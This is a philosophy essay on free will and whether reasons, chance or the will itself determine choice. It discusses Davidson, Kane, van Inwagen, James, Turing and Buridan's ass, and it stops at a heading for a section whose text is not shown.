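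In "Permission to Believe" (2014), the permissivist Miriam Schoenfield answered that people assess evidence by their own standards, which include how much weight they give to simplicity or to testimony. A person regards her standards as a better guide to the truth than a random pill, so she has a good reason to refuse the pill. But if she admits that other people's standards are just as rational, she still has to explain why she trusts her own. She may be able to say only that everyone has to reason from some standards and that these are hers.

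The uniqueness thesis has its own difficulty, because nobody has found an agreed rule for choosing the starting credences. Laplace's rule was to treat possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. It works for his three urns, but elsewhere it can give conflicting answers. Bas van Fraassen described a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. The probability that the next cube has a side of 1 centimetre or less is one half if all lengths are equally likely, but one eighth if all volumes are equally likely, because a 1-centimetre cube has a volume of 1 cubic centimetre and the largest cube has a volume of 8.

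Philosophers' disagreements also raise a problem for strict standards of evidence. Peter van Inwagen, in *Is It Wrong Everywhere, Always, and for Anyone to Believe Anything on Insufficient Evidence?*, asks what would happen if people applied Clifford's principle consistently. He believes that determinism would rule out free will. David Lewis, whose intelligence he greatly admired, knew all the same arguments and disagreed. If they had the same evidence, it seems that one of them believed more than it supported. The same problem arises for most opinions in philosophy and politics. Van Inwagen considers whether he has an insight that Lewis lacked and that he himself cannot put into words. Their evidence would then have differed, but anyone can claim such an insight, including Clifford's shipowner.

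If permissivism is true, even perfectly rational people need something besides evidence to arrive at their beliefs, and temperament is one candidate. If the uniqueness thesis is true, evidence settles what people ought to believe, but real people will still often believe something else. Neither result counts against determination by reasons, which takes a person's beliefs as given. If Karl thinks rain is unlikely because he is an optimist, his temperament affects his choice through his belief, and his beliefs and desires together may still determine what he does.

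### Beliefs that help to make themselves true

Sometimes the truth of a belief depends on whether anyone holds it. James gave the example of wondering whether another person likes you. If you assume that he does and treat him with trust, he may well come to like you. If you stand aloof until he proves that he likes you, James put the odds at ten to one that he never will.

Suppose Karl has a new neighbour. If Karl expects the neighbour to like him, he will be friendly, and the chance that the neighbour likes him will be 0.9. If he expects a cold reception, he will keep his distance, and the chance will be 0.1. A credence of either 0.9 or 0.1 would therefore be accurate if Karl held it. Both credences fit all the evidence about the neighbour's character, so Karl cannot use that evidence to choose between them.

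James thought such cases refuted the rule that belief must never go beyond the evidence. A follower of Clifford could reply that Karl need not break the rule. He could act in a friendly way while keeping an open mind, though warmth may be harder to fake than this suggests. Or, if he knows how his expectations affect his behaviour, then once he expects to be liked he has good evidence that he will be. This keeps the rule, but the follower must concede that the evidence allows Karl to form either belief.

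James also described a few robbers who loot a whole train of passengers. The robbers can count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot before anybody backs him up. If all the passengers believed that the others would rise with them, they would all rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. Unlike in the case of the neighbour, one passenger's faith achieves nothing unless the others share it. If he has good evidence that they don't, acting on his faith will probably get him killed.

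James had been making a similar point since 1878, when he criticised the philosopher Herbert Spencer, who explained the evolution of mind as an organism's adjustment to its environment. In *Remarks on Spencer's definition of mind as correspondence*, James (1878) objected that a knower is also an actor rather than someone passively reflecting the world, and that beliefs lead to actions that change the world and so help make some beliefs true. He added that survival is only one of the things people care about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he listed play, art, philosophy, religious feeling and wit among the interests that make mere existence tolerable, and accused Spencer of presenting his own preferred goal as a fact about minds.

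This is a good objection to the idea that the environment alone could determine what a mind does. Two people in the same surroundings may act differently because they want different things, and each may bring about the future he expected. But someone who thinks beliefs and desires settle every choice can accept this, because interests are desires. James wrote that the mind has "a spontaneity, a vote", but his criticism of Spencer doesn't rule out that a person's beliefs and desires determine that vote.

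### Acting on an urge

Impulse threatens the view that reasons determine action only if it affects the act without first changing the person's beliefs. John Maynard Keynes thought something like this is common in business. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he argued that people have very little basis for estimating what a railway or a copper mine will earn in ten years. He wrote that most decisions to act when the results lie far in the future come from "animal spirits", which he described as "a spontaneous urge to action rather than inaction". He contrasted this with averaging the benefits weighted by their probabilities, the calculation that expected utility theory recommends.

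Suppose a factory would cost 100 to build and would return 250 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. It is worth building, on average, if the chance of success is above 0.4. If the evidence only narrows that chance to between 0.3 and 0.5, the expected profit is between −25 and 25, which does not settle whether to build. The owner must still choose, since waiting means not building, and will build if cheerful but not if gloomy.

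Someone who thinks reasons determine action can reply that the cheerful owner is more confident of success, whether or not the evidence justifies it, and that her confidence is a belief. This may often be true, but Keynes described an urge to act, which a person could have without any opinion about her chances. He also said that people calculate where they can and often fall back on whim, sentiment or chance for the rest, so he did not think investors were simply irrational.

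Rosalind Hursthouse's "Arational Actions" (1991) describes another group of acts, such as jumping for joy, ruffling a child's hair out of affection, and kicking a car that will not start. In one example, Jane, in a wave of hatred for Joan, tears at Joan's photograph and gouges out the eyes. Jane does this intentionally, but not to achieve anything. She does not believe it will hurt Joan, and she would not have done it if the emotion had not gripped her.

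Hursthouse attacks Davidson's view that a reason consists of a favourable attitude and a belief. We can always supply such a pair, as we can for a man who smashes a plate in despair. Jane wanted to scratch out the eyes in the photograph and believed she could do it with her nails. Hursthouse accepts that Jane wanted to do it, but denies that this was her reason. The desire came and went with her hatred, and she could say nothing in favour of the act except that she felt like it.

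How much Jane's case matters depends on what counts as a reason. If a passing want is enough, her beliefs and desires may have fully determined her act. If a person must see some point in what she does, Jane acted intentionally without a reason, so reasons do not determine every intentional act.

### Acting against one's own judgement

Jane may never have asked herself whether tearing the photograph was a good idea. In weakness of will, a person does ask, reaches an answer and acts against it. Davidson set out the difficulty in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), using three principles that all seem true:

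1. If someone wants to do one thing more than another and believes she is free to do either, then she will do the first if she does either of them intentionally.
2. If someone judges that it would be better to do one thing than another, then she wants to do it more.
3. People sometimes act intentionally against their own judgement of what is best.

The first two principles together imply that if a person judges it better to take the umbrella than to leave it, and thinks she is free to do either, she will take it if she does either intentionally. But according to the third, people in that position sometimes leave it.

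Davidson accepted all three and argued that they only appear to conflict, because "judging better" has two meanings. He compared practical reasoning with forecasting. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky in the evening makes it unlikely. Both statements can be true because each describes only what one piece of evidence supports. In the same way, a person can judge that one act is better in the light of all the reasons she has considered, without drawing the unconditional conclusion that it is better. Davidson thought that the second principle was about unconditional judgements, and that a weak-willed person acts against only her judgement in the light of all her reasons.

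In Davidson's best-known example, a tired man has settled into bed when he remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. His teeth are strong, one night will do little harm, and getting up will spoil his rest. Taking everything into account, he judges it better to stay in bed, but he gets up and brushes his teeth anyway. He has a reason to brush them, but no reason to act on it over reasons he considers better. Davidson concluded that such a person cannot fully understand his own behaviour. The example also shows that weakness of will need not involve giving in to pleasure, since the man acts from a sense of duty.

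Davidson's solution depends on the claim that nobody acts against an unconditional judgement, but critics think people do. A man may light a cigarette while thinking, without qualification, that it would be better not to. If so, the second principle is the one to give up, as *Plato, Hare and Davidson on akrasia* suggested, and how strongly a person wants something can differ from how good they think it is.

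Either way, the first principle, that people do what they most want to do, survives. Weakness of will is therefore a clearer refutation of Socrates's claim that judgement determines action than of the claim that beliefs and desires determine it.

### A reversal without a change of belief

An example in which we know the strength of each desire in advance can help us see whether impulse can do more than this. Ruth can have a reward of 60 on one date or 100 a month later, but not both. She knows the amounts and dates from the start and is certain that either reward would arrive. Any reward she has to wait for, however long the wait, attracts her only half as much as it would if it were immediate. Economists call this present bias.

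While both rewards are still in the future, the first is worth 30 to her and the second 50, so she plans to wait for the second. When the first becomes available, it is worth its full 60 and the second is still worth 50, so she takes the first.

Caring less about the future would not by itself produce this reversal. For example, it would not occur if the value of a reward halved with every month of delay.

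| | Present bias: first reward | Present bias: second reward | Halving every month: first reward | Halving every month: second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month before the first reward | 30 | 50 | 30 | 25 |
| When the first reward is at hand | 60 | 50 | 60 | 50 |

A person who discounts at a steady monthly rate prefers the first reward on both dates, so she may be short-sighted, but she never abandons a plan. Ruth changes her mind only because she gives extra weight to what is available immediately. In "Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting" (1997), David Laibson combined a rule of this form with a steady discount to explain why people tie up their savings where they cannot easily spend them. If Ruth foresees her change of mind, she has a reason to take similar precautions. A month before the first reward, she would pay up to 20 to have someone withhold it from her.

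Socrates would say that the nearer reward looked bigger to Ruth than it was. But she can read the figures and, if asked, would say that the second reward was larger. She has learned nothing new about either reward, only that the day she expected has come.

Ruth may tell herself, with the money in front of her, that taking it would be best after all. She then does not act against her judgement, so on the usual definition she does not show weakness of will. Richard Holton argued in "Intention and Weakness of Will" (1999) that this definition misses what people ordinarily mean. On his account, people form resolutions to hold out against desires they expect to have later, and they are weak-willed if they revise those resolutions too readily when the desires arrive. If Ruth resolved to wait and then talks herself out of it, she is weak-willed, even though she does what she now thinks best. Holton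 treats acting against one's judgement as a separate matter, which he calls *akrasia*. A man who thinks he ought to give up meat, has never resolved to do so, and calmly eats it every day acts against his judgement but breaks no resolution.

The phrase "too readily" matters because some resolutions should be revised. If Ruth heard that whoever had promised the 100 was going bankrupt, she would be sensible to take the 60. On Holton's account, then, a change of plan is not enough to show that someone was weak-willed. We also have to know whether she had a good enough reason to reconsider, and in Ruth's case all that has changed is that the money is within reach.

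Suppose Ruth thinks a month's wait matters very little, both when she makes her plan and when she abandons it. Her evidence about the rewards and her considered values are the same on both dates. The nearness of the money changes her choice, though she does not treat it as a reason. If a person's reasons are her beliefs together with what she values on reflection, Ruth's choice was not determined by her reasons.

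A defender can reply that nearness strengthened her desire for the first reward and that she acted on her strongest desire. In one sense this is correct. But to predict which desire would be strongest, he needs the rule about halving delayed rewards, and that rule describes how delay affects her, not something she counts in favour of taking the money. If he includes every such effect among her desires, he protects his thesis by making it very hard to refute.

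None of this supports the idea that the choice was undetermined. Anyone who knows the amounts, the dates and the rule can work out that Ruth will plan to wait and on which day she will abandon the plan. Real people are less regular, but their irregularity may have causes too. An impulse can override a person's reasons and still follow from earlier events as strictly as anything else in nature.

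## The view that some choices are matters of chance

People who think that some choices are matters of chance deny that earlier events determine every choice. They think Ruth might have left her umbrella at home even if the past had been exactly the same. Most came to this view because they were convinced that people sometimes choose freely and accepted an argument that nobody could do so if determinism were true. Few came to it by finding chance events in a brain.

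### The Consequence Argument

The best-known argument of this kind is the Consequence Argument. Van Inwagen recalls in *Thinking about Free Will* that it occurred to him in 1965, when a fellow graduate student told him that most philosophers thought free will and determinism were compatible. It took him ten years to get it into print, because journal referees were sure that its conclusion was false. In outline, the argument is that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past. Neither of these is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either.

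The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* sets out the version that philosophers have discussed most. Let H describe the complete state of the world at some time before there were any people, let L state all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth at all, such as that Ruth takes her umbrella. Write N(p) for "p is true, and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about it". The argument uses two rules:

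- Alpha: if p is logically necessary, then N(p).
- Beta: if N(p), and N(if p then q), then N(q).

It then runs as follows:

1. Necessarily, if H and L are both true, then P is true. (This is what determinism implies.)
2. Necessarily, if H, then (if L, then P). (This is step 1 rearranged.)
3. N(if H, then (if L, then P)). (From 2, by Alpha.)
4. N(H). (Nobody has a choice about the distant past.)
5. N(if L, then P). (From 3 and 4, by Beta.)
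6. N(L). (Nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.)
7. N(P). (From 5 and 6, by Beta.)

If the argument works, Ruth had no choice about taking her umbrella, and nobody has ever had a choice about anything.

Van Inwagen's argument looks a little like a well-known fallacy, but it does not commit it. Necessarily, if it is true that it will rain tomorrow, then it will rain tomorrow. The fallacy is to conclude that if this is true, the rain is necessary. Van Inwagen claims only that nobody had a choice about Ruth's act, not that it was logically necessary, and he needs the inference rule Beta to reach that conclusion. Beta is plausible in ordinary cases. If nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, and nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

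But Thomas McKay and David Johnson showed in 1996 that Beta is invalid. Suppose nobody tosses a fair coin, though somebody could have. The coin does not land heads, and nobody had a choice about that, since nobody can make a fair coin land heads. Likewise, nobody had a choice about its not landing tails. If Alpha and Beta were both valid, it would follow that nobody had a choice about its landing neither way. But anyone who could have tossed it did have a choice about that.

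Van Inwagen accepted the counterexample and changed the meaning of N. N(p) now means that p is true and nobody could ever have done anything such that, had they done it, p *might* have been false. The coin is no longer a counterexample, because if someone had tossed it, it might have landed heads. The premises about the past and the laws are as plausible as before.

Compatibilists have had more success by asking what it means to be able to do something. Some proposed that Ruth was able to leave the umbrella if she would have left it had she tried. On this definition, the premises are true, because nobody who tried to change the distant past would succeed. But the conclusion is false, because determinism allows that Ruth would have left the umbrella if she had tried. The definition has trouble with someone who has a terror of snakes. She might touch one if she tried, and so count as able to,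 even though she can't bring herself to try. Even compatibilists have given up the simplest versions of this definition.

David Lewis, the critic of "desire as belief", replied in 1981 without defining ability. Suppose that determinism is true, that Ruth took the umbrella, and that she was able to leave it. Had she left it, the past or the laws would have had to be different. That seems to give her an incredible power over one or the other. Lewis answered that the argument confuses two claims:

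- Ruth was able to do something such that, if she had done it, the laws would have been different.
- Ruth was able to do something that would have *caused* the laws to be different.

A compatibilist needs the first claim but not the second, and only the second is incredible. On Lewis's account, if Ruth had left the umbrella, the past would have been the same until shortly before her decision, when events would have departed very slightly from the actual laws. Her decision would have come after that departure, so it would not have caused it.

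I think many people will still find it hard to believe that Ruth could have done something that required different laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the disagreement to an ambiguity in common sense. Everyone agrees that the past and the laws limit what we can do. This may mean that we cannot causally affect them, which is consistent with determinism. It may also mean that we can do only what is consistent with them as they are, which leads almost directly to van Inwagen's conclusion.

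In a 2009 survey that van Inwagen cites, about 59 per cent of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, and about 14 per cent libertarianism. He suspects that many of them used these words differently from him. Anyone who accepts his argument must reject either free choice or determinism, but the argument provides no evidence that determinism is false.

### The swerve, and Peirce on necessity

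The Greek philosopher Epicurus, who died in 270 BC, believed that everything consists of atoms moving through empty space. According to his Roman follower Lucretius, the atoms occasionally swerve very slightly, at no fixed time or place. Lucretius used the swerve to explain how atoms that were all falling straight down could collide. He also thought that if each motion followed from an earlier one in a fixed order, living creatures would lack the power to go where they want.

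It is unclear how a swerving atom was supposed to help, and too little of Epicurus's writing survives for us to know whether he had a worked-out model (Doyle 2010, *Jamesian Free Will, the Two-Stage Model of William James*). His rivals the Stoics ridiculed the idea. Chrysippus, one of their leaders, claimed that a single uncaused movement would make the universe fall apart. This was surely an exaggeration, but the Stoics also raised the better objection that a person seems no more responsible for a random movement of her atoms than for one that fate imposed on her.

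The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce gave more general reasons for believing in chance in "The Doctrine of Necessity Examined" (1892). He had spent years making precise physical measurements, and he denied that measurement could ever show that the laws of nature hold exactly. If a law predicts a length of 100 millimetres and careful measurements give results between 99.99 and 100.01, the results are evidence that nature is regular to within about one part in ten thousand. They don't show whether the remaining scatter comes from imperfect instruments or from nature itself. Peirce observed that more precise measurements reliably reveal small departures from any law, and that scientists habitually attribute these to error.

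Peirce also thought that exact laws could not explain why the world is so varied. An exact law always gives the same result from the same starting conditions, so a determinist has to say that all the variety we see was there from the beginning, in some other arrangement. Peirce preferred to suppose that small spontaneous departures from law keep adding to the variety, and that the laws themselves grew gradually out of something less regular.

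The argument from measurement is a good reason to regard determinism as unproven, but it is equally consistent with determinism being true. The argument from variety is weaker, because saying that the world's variety arose by chance is not much more satisfying than saying that the world has always been this varied. Peirce also thought that chance freed the will from necessity, but Doyle finds no definite account in Peirce's work of how it did so.

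### James's two streets

James dealt with choice more directly in "The Dilemma of Determinism", an 1884 lecture to divinity students at Harvard. He complained that the word "freedom" had such pleasant associations that even determinists claimed it. He called these people soft determinists, and those who were willing to talk of fate and bondage hard determinists. He preferred to argue about "chance", a word nobody wanted to claim.

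James asked his audience to imagine that he chooses to walk home by Divinity Avenue rather than Oxford Street. The powers governing the universe then wipe out the ten minutes of his walk and put him back at the door of the hall, with everything as it was, and this time he takes Oxford Street. A determinist has to believe that one of these walks was impossible from the beginning of time. But James doubted that even the most committed determinist could tell which one by looking, because either walk, once taken, would seem to follow naturally from what came before.

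He suggested that people fear chance because they imagine that a chance event must be a crazy one. He argued that "chance" is a purely negative word. Saying that something happened by chance means only that earlier events did not guarantee it. The event may be good or bad, and may fit perfectly with everything around it, just as a gift may be exactly what someone needed even though she had no claim to it.

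James also used this point to answer a common objection. The historian John Fiske had written that if acts of will had no causes, a mother might strangle her first-born child while feeling only the love that had always made her cherish it. James replied that believers in free will think only that more than one option is possible when several really tempt someone, not that people might do just anything. For example, he might have taken either street, but that does not mean he might have left by an upstairs window.

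This limited kind of chance need not make the whole future unpredictable. James imagined a chess expert playing a novice. The expert cannot foresee the novice's moves, but he knows every possible move and how to answer it, so he is certain to win. James used the comparison to argue that God could leave some choices open and still be sure how the world would end.

### The argument from regret

None of this is evidence that chance exists, and James did not think any observation could settle the matter. We can observe what happened, but the dispute is about whether something else could have happened. James based his case for chance on regret instead of observation.

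His example was a recent murder in Brockton, Massachusetts. A man who had grown tired of his wife lured her to a lonely place, shot her four times, and killed her with a rock as she asked whether he had done it by accident. We regret such a murder, which means we judge that something else ought to have happened instead. If determinism is true, nothing else could have happened. The determinist then has two options, which form the dilemma of the title.

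James argued that a determinist who keeps the regret cannot sensibly regret only the murder, because the murder was an inevitable part of the whole. The determinist has to regret the entire universe as a place where what ought to be is impossible, a view James called pessimism.

A determinist who regrets a murder can also give up the regret and trust that the murder was somehow for the best. But if determinism is true, people's regrets about murders are inevitable too. If the murder was for the best, the regret is a mistake, so the universe still contains something that ought not to be there. James saw only one escape, which was to say that murder and mistaken regret are both good because the world's purpose is to deepen our understanding of good and evil rather than to bring about good things. He called this subjectivism. He admitted that it was consistent and even attractive, but he thought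 that people who seriously believed it would stop caring about what they did. A world with chance in it seemed to him easier to accept, since it might turn out better than it has so far. He presented this as a personal conviction rather than a proof.

Chapman Cohen, a British freethinker, replied to James in *Determinism or Free-Will?* (1919) that "chance" describes only the state of our knowledge. He argued that both walks home look equally natural because we do not know what caused the choice. James wanted to get home and barely cared how, so a trivial influence could have settled which way he went. If one route had meant wading through a mile of water five feet deep, nobody would have found the two equally natural. Cohen thought that someone who knew all the conditions would be unable even to conceive of one of the walks.

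This explains why the two streets prove nothing against determinism, but James had not claimed that they did. Cohen assumed that complete knowledge of the conditions would leave only one outcome open, which James denied.

Cohen was more persuasive about regret. He argued that regret is useful because a man who regrets an act is less likely to repeat it, so his regret is one of the causes that determine what he does next. To say that murder ought not to happen is to say that people can be brought up not to commit it. Cohen added that we regret death, and could regret the sun's loss of energy into space, without thinking that anyone could prevent either.

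James could have replied that this explains why regret is useful but not whether it is ever correct. But I think the example of death answers that too. Without believing that anything could have saved a friend, a person can judge that it would have been better if he had lived. If so, the determinist can regret the Brockton murder without regretting the universe. He may have to give up the further thought that the murderer, exactly as he was at that moment, could have stopped, and that takes us back to the Consequence Argument.

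### Chance before the choice

If chance plays a part in free choice, it matters at what stage it does so. In two-stage models, chance helps supply the options or considerations, and a process that need not involve chance selects among them. Doyle credits James with the first such model and lists about a dozen later ones. Several authors compare the process to evolution, in which mutations arise at random and natural selection keeps the useful ones.

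James's example of the two streets does not fit the model, although he did write that new ideas begin as accidental products of an unstable brain and that we learn what movements we can make by first making them involuntarily. In the example, both routes were already in his mind when he reached the door, and he imagined choosing differently with everything else unchanged, so the chance was in the choice itself.

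The physicist Arthur Holly Compton suggested in 1931 that the brain might magnify the chance behaviour of single particles, much as a particle detector wired to a stick of dynamite does. The philosopher Karl Popper long thought this useless, because magnified chance would produce only random movements. By 1977 he had changed his mind and argued that a selection from a random set of proposals need not itself be random.

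Daniel Dennett gave the clearest version in 1978, although he was a compatibilist. According to his model, a person facing an important decision goes through these steps:

1. Something in her mind, whose output is partly undetermined, produces a series of considerations.
2. She rejects those that seem irrelevant, consciously or not.
3. She reasons from the rest, and if she is reasonable, they explain and even predict her decision.
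4. At some point she decides that she has thought enough, though she knows that more thought might change her mind.

Suppose Ruth has a free Saturday. She would value a visit to her sister Anna at 8, a long walk at 6 and tidying the house at 3. The walk and the tidying are bound to occur to her, but there is only an even chance that she will think of visiting Anna. If she does, she visits Anna, and if she doesn't, she goes for a walk. Determinism is false in this example, yet Ruth always does what she most wants among the things she has thought of.

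Dennett listed several advantages of the model. The person's intelligence makes the difference between good and bad decisions, and moral education can improve how she selects. Nobody has time to consider everything, so sampling is efficient. He thought the model's most important advantage was that it makes sense of our feeling that we are the authors of our decisions.

All these advantages would remain if the considerations only seemed random and in fact followed from earlier events. Dennett himself argued in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that real indeterminism would add nothing of value. A libertarian may also feel that the chance comes too early, because once Ruth has thought of Anna, her visit is as inevitable as it would be under determinism.

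### Chance in the choice itself

Robert Kane, probably the best-known defender of chance in free choice, held that some choices remain open until the person makes them. In *The Significance of Free Will* (1996), he described a businesswoman who sees someone being attacked in an alley while she is on her way to a meeting very important to her career. She feels she ought to stop and call for help, but she is also ambitious and wants to hurry on to the meeting.

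Kane thought that such a conflict might stir up activity in the brain that is chaotic in the mathematician's sense, so that tiny differences grow into large ones. This activity could then magnify chance events in individual nerve cells, and nothing beforehand would determine what she does. He later added that she is trying to make both choices at once. She is trying to overcome her ambition and do what is right, and also to overcome her scruples and get to the meeting. Each effort hinders the other and makes it uncertain whether the other will succeed.

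Whether she stops because of her conscience or walks on because of her ambition, she does something she was trying to do, so she acts intentionally and for her own reasons. But those reasons do not determine which choice she makes, so determination by reasons is false in this case.

Kane did not think that most choices are like this. He held that torn decisions gradually shape a person's character, and that she can be responsible for later acts that her character makes inevitable. Van Inwagen reached a similar position by a different argument. He came to think that someone who sees decisive reasons for one option cannot choose the other, so free choices happen only when the reasons do not clearly favour either side. On his view, a person who answers the telephone without thinking could not have let it ring. A corrupt politician may likewise be unable to refuse a bribe that nobody is likely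 to discover, but van Inwagen held that he is still to blame for the results if his earlier free choices made him that sort of man. Dennett thanked van Inwagen for this conclusion, which he thought reduced the whole position to absurdity.

### A thousand replays

The classic objection to any view of this kind is that no one controls a chance event. Van Inwagen named it the *Mind* argument, after the journal in which philosophers kept publishing it. A former student of James, writing as R. E. Hobart, published the most vivid version there in 1934. He wrote that an undetermined act of will would be like a person's legs suddenly carrying her off where she did not prefer to go.

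Van Inwagen sharpened the objection in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000), in a passage that *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes. Alice chooses to tell the truth rather than lie. God then returns the universe a thousand times to exactly the state it was in just before her choice, and lets it run again each time. Suppose that, counting the original occasion, she tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times. As we watch the total grow, we become convinced that what she does in the next replay is a matter of chance. But the original occasion was no different from the replays, and whether God later repeats it cannot affect how it happened the first time, so it seems that her original choice was a matter of chance too.

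Pruss (2022) divides the possible results of a very long series of replays into three: the proportion of truths may settle somewhere between 0 and 1, Alice may do the same thing every time, or the proportion may never settle. None of these is what a libertarian would hope for. Identical results would suggest that something had determined the choice, and a proportion that never settled would hardly show more control than one that did. I therefore doubt that the proportions themselves are the problem. If Alice freely chose for good reasons in every replay, her choices would still produce some proportion of truths. The replays are troubling because they remind us that nothing about Alice differs between the cases where she lies and those where she doesn't.

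In the two-stage model, replays of Ruth's Saturday morning differ before she chooses. In about 500 of 1,000 replays, she thinks of Anna and visits her. In the others, she does not think of Anna and goes for a walk. Each choice is clearly Ruth's doing, because it follows from what she wants and what she has in mind. She does not control whether she thinks of Anna, but nobody controls that in ordinary life either. The replays do not undermine the model, because its second stage works exactly as a compatibilist would expect. For the same reason, the model will disappoint anyone who wanted Ruth to be able to choose otherwise with the same things in mind.

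In Kane's model, the businesswoman might stop in 500 replays and walk on in the other 500. Her thoughts, her reasons and the two efforts she has under way are the same in all of them until the moment she chooses, so it is unclear what makes her stopping her own doing.

Kane replied in "Responsibility, Luck, and Chance" (1999) that people can be responsible for results that might not have come about. Suppose a man in a rage swings his arm at his wife's glass table, meaning to smash it, and a chance event in the nerves of his arm could weaken the blow, so that it is undetermined whether the table will break. If it does break, he can't excuse himself by blaming chance, because he was trying to break it and he succeeded. Kane held that the businesswoman's case is the same, except that she is trying to do two things, so whichever she does, she succeeds at something she was trying to do.

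I think this is a good answer to Hobart, whose walker is carried off where she does not prefer to go, but a weaker answer to van Inwagen. The man with the table was trying to do only one thing, and we blame him because he would have been glad to do it in every replay. In the replays where the businesswoman stops, her efforts explain why she stops, but not why she stops *rather than* walking on, since she makes the same efforts in the replays where she walks on. Kane accepted that chance reduces a person's control beforehand over which choice she will make, but denied that this leaves her without control when she makes it. Critics have also doubted whether someone can sensibly try to make two choices she knows are incompatible.

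Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians cannot plausibly distinguish undetermined acts from openly randomised results, which nobody would count as free. Suppose that whenever the businesswoman is torn, a device in her brain checks whether a radium atom has decayed and strengthens one of her two efforts accordingly. She would still act for her own reasons and succeed in something she was trying to do, yet most people would say that the device had chosen for her. A defender of Kane can answer that chance in her own nerve cells is part of her effort, while the device interferes with it from outside. But it is hard to see why she would have more control over an atom because it belongs to one of her cells.

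Van Inwagen thinks free choice is incompatible with determinism and admits he cannot see how it is compatible with chance. He believes in it anyway, so he calls it a mystery. Other libertarians hold that the agent herself, and not any event within her, causes the choice.

### Chance in brains

Even if some quantum events are irreducibly matters of chance, it does not follow that any human choice is. The usual interpretation of quantum mechanics implies that there are such events, while Bohm's theory denies it. Speaks (2006) notes in *Van Inwagen's incompatibilism* that quantum indeterminacy is compatible with many parts of the world being deterministic for all practical purposes.

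Chance tends to average out in large numbers. Suppose that a nerve cell has 10,000 tiny channels, each equally likely to be open or closed, independently of the others. The number open will usually be within 100 of 5,000. If the cell needs at least 6,000 open channels to fire, chance will practically never make it fire. If it needs only 5,000, chance will make it fire about half the time. So chance at this scale could affect a choice mainly when the brain is already very close to the tipping point between two options, which is where Kane's view requires it to.

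Brains are noisy. A signal often fails to cross the junction between two nerve cells, and neuroscientists describe such failures with probabilities. But these probabilities might reflect only our ignorance of heat and molecular collisions, just as the probabilities for a tossed coin reflect our ignorance of the details of the toss. The neurobiologist Martin Heisenberg, whose work Doyle discusses, points out that bacteria tumble in random directions when searching for food, and that fruit flies start new behaviour without any outside stimulus. This is evidence that organisms use variation, but it doesn't settle whether the variation is irreducibly random.

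The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that delicate quantum states in nerve cells would break down in less than a trillionth of a second, far faster than the cells signal to one another. This counts against theories that the brain works as a quantum computer. It does not exclude chance, because on the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, how such a state breaks down may be a matter of chance. Nobody knows whether irreducible chance ever determines what a person does.

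### Turing's random element

If free choice required only chance, it would be easy to build into a machine. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing described a digital computer with a random element. One of its instructions might be to throw a die, or do something equivalent electronically, and store the result. He noted that people sometimes say such a machine has free will, but he would not use the phrase himself.

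He did think that randomness could be useful to a machine that learns. Suppose we want a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. We could start at 51 and count up to 81, or we could try numbers at random. A systematic search wastes a lot of time if it begins in a long stretch without solutions. Trying numbers at random is very close to the first stage of a two-stage model, in which a random process generates options and a different process then checks them.

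Turing also remarked that we can't normally tell by watching a machine whether it has a random element, because a machine that used the digits of π would look much the same as a random one. In a 1951 radio talk, "Can Digital Computers Think?", he said that a machine imitating a brain would have to appear to have free will, and that a roulette wheel or a supply of radium might help it do so. But he thought neither was necessary, since it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour seems random to anyone who does not know how it works. (The randomness in a language model's choice of words usually comes from a deterministic calculation of this kind.) He warned that a random element would not solve the main problem of how to program a machine to imitate a brain.

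In a two-stage model, the digits of π would work as well as radium, except that they would not break the link between the past and the choice. Kane's view would require radium or something like it, and also a machine that had conflicting reasons of its own and was trying to act on both. Suppose somebody built two such machines that differed only in that one used radium and the other used π. If the Consequence Argument is sound, only the machine with radium could ever choose freely, although both would deliberate in the same way and nobody watching could tell which was which.

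## The view that the will adds something of its own

Some philosophers deny that every choice must either result from earlier motives or be a matter of chance. They think the person choosing can contribute something that nothing about her beforehand had determined. The idea is most attractive when someone has considered all her reasons and they still do not settle what she should do.

### The donkey and the two bales

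A hungry donkey stands exactly halfway between two identical bales of hay. If only its motives can move it, and they pull equally in both directions, it seems it must stay there and starve. People call the donkey Buridan's ass, after the fourteenth-century French philosopher Jean Buridan, although the story does not appear in any of his surviving works. The theologian al-Ghazali had told a version in the eleventh century, in which a man may take only one of two dates that are exactly alike. The man would obviously take one, so al-Ghazali concluded that the will is a power to single out one of two things that do not differ.

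A donkey between two equal bales of hay needs no special power to choose one. Leibniz pointed out that for a perfect tie, a plane through the middle of the donkey would have to divide the whole universe, including the donkey's insides, into matching halves. That never happens, and a tiny difference is enough to move the donkey. Suppose each bale pulls on the donkey with an average strength of 10, but noise in the donkey's nerves makes each pull vary by up to 0.1 from moment to moment. The two pulls will almost never be equal, and once the donkey steps towards one bale, that bale is nearer and pulls harder. The noise need not involve any irreducible chance.

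Noise makes a long deadlock very unlikely, but not impossible. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued in "Buridan's Principle", written in 1984, that nothing can choose between two options based on a continuously varying quantity and be certain of finishing by a fixed deadline. A donkey goes left if it starts well to the left, and right if it starts well to the right. If small changes in its starting point make only small changes in where it is a minute later, there is some starting point in between from which it will still be hesitating after a minute. Electronic circuits have the same problem, so engineers allow them enough time to make failures rare.

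People get out of deadlocks in much the same way as the donkey. In *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, James (1918) describes someone so tired of hesitating that even a bad decision seems better than none. Some accident then settles his choice, though the opposite accident might have settled it the other way. Or he finds himself already acting, as if his nerves had discharged by themselves, and is so relieved to be moving that he throws himself into it.

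### Picking and choosing

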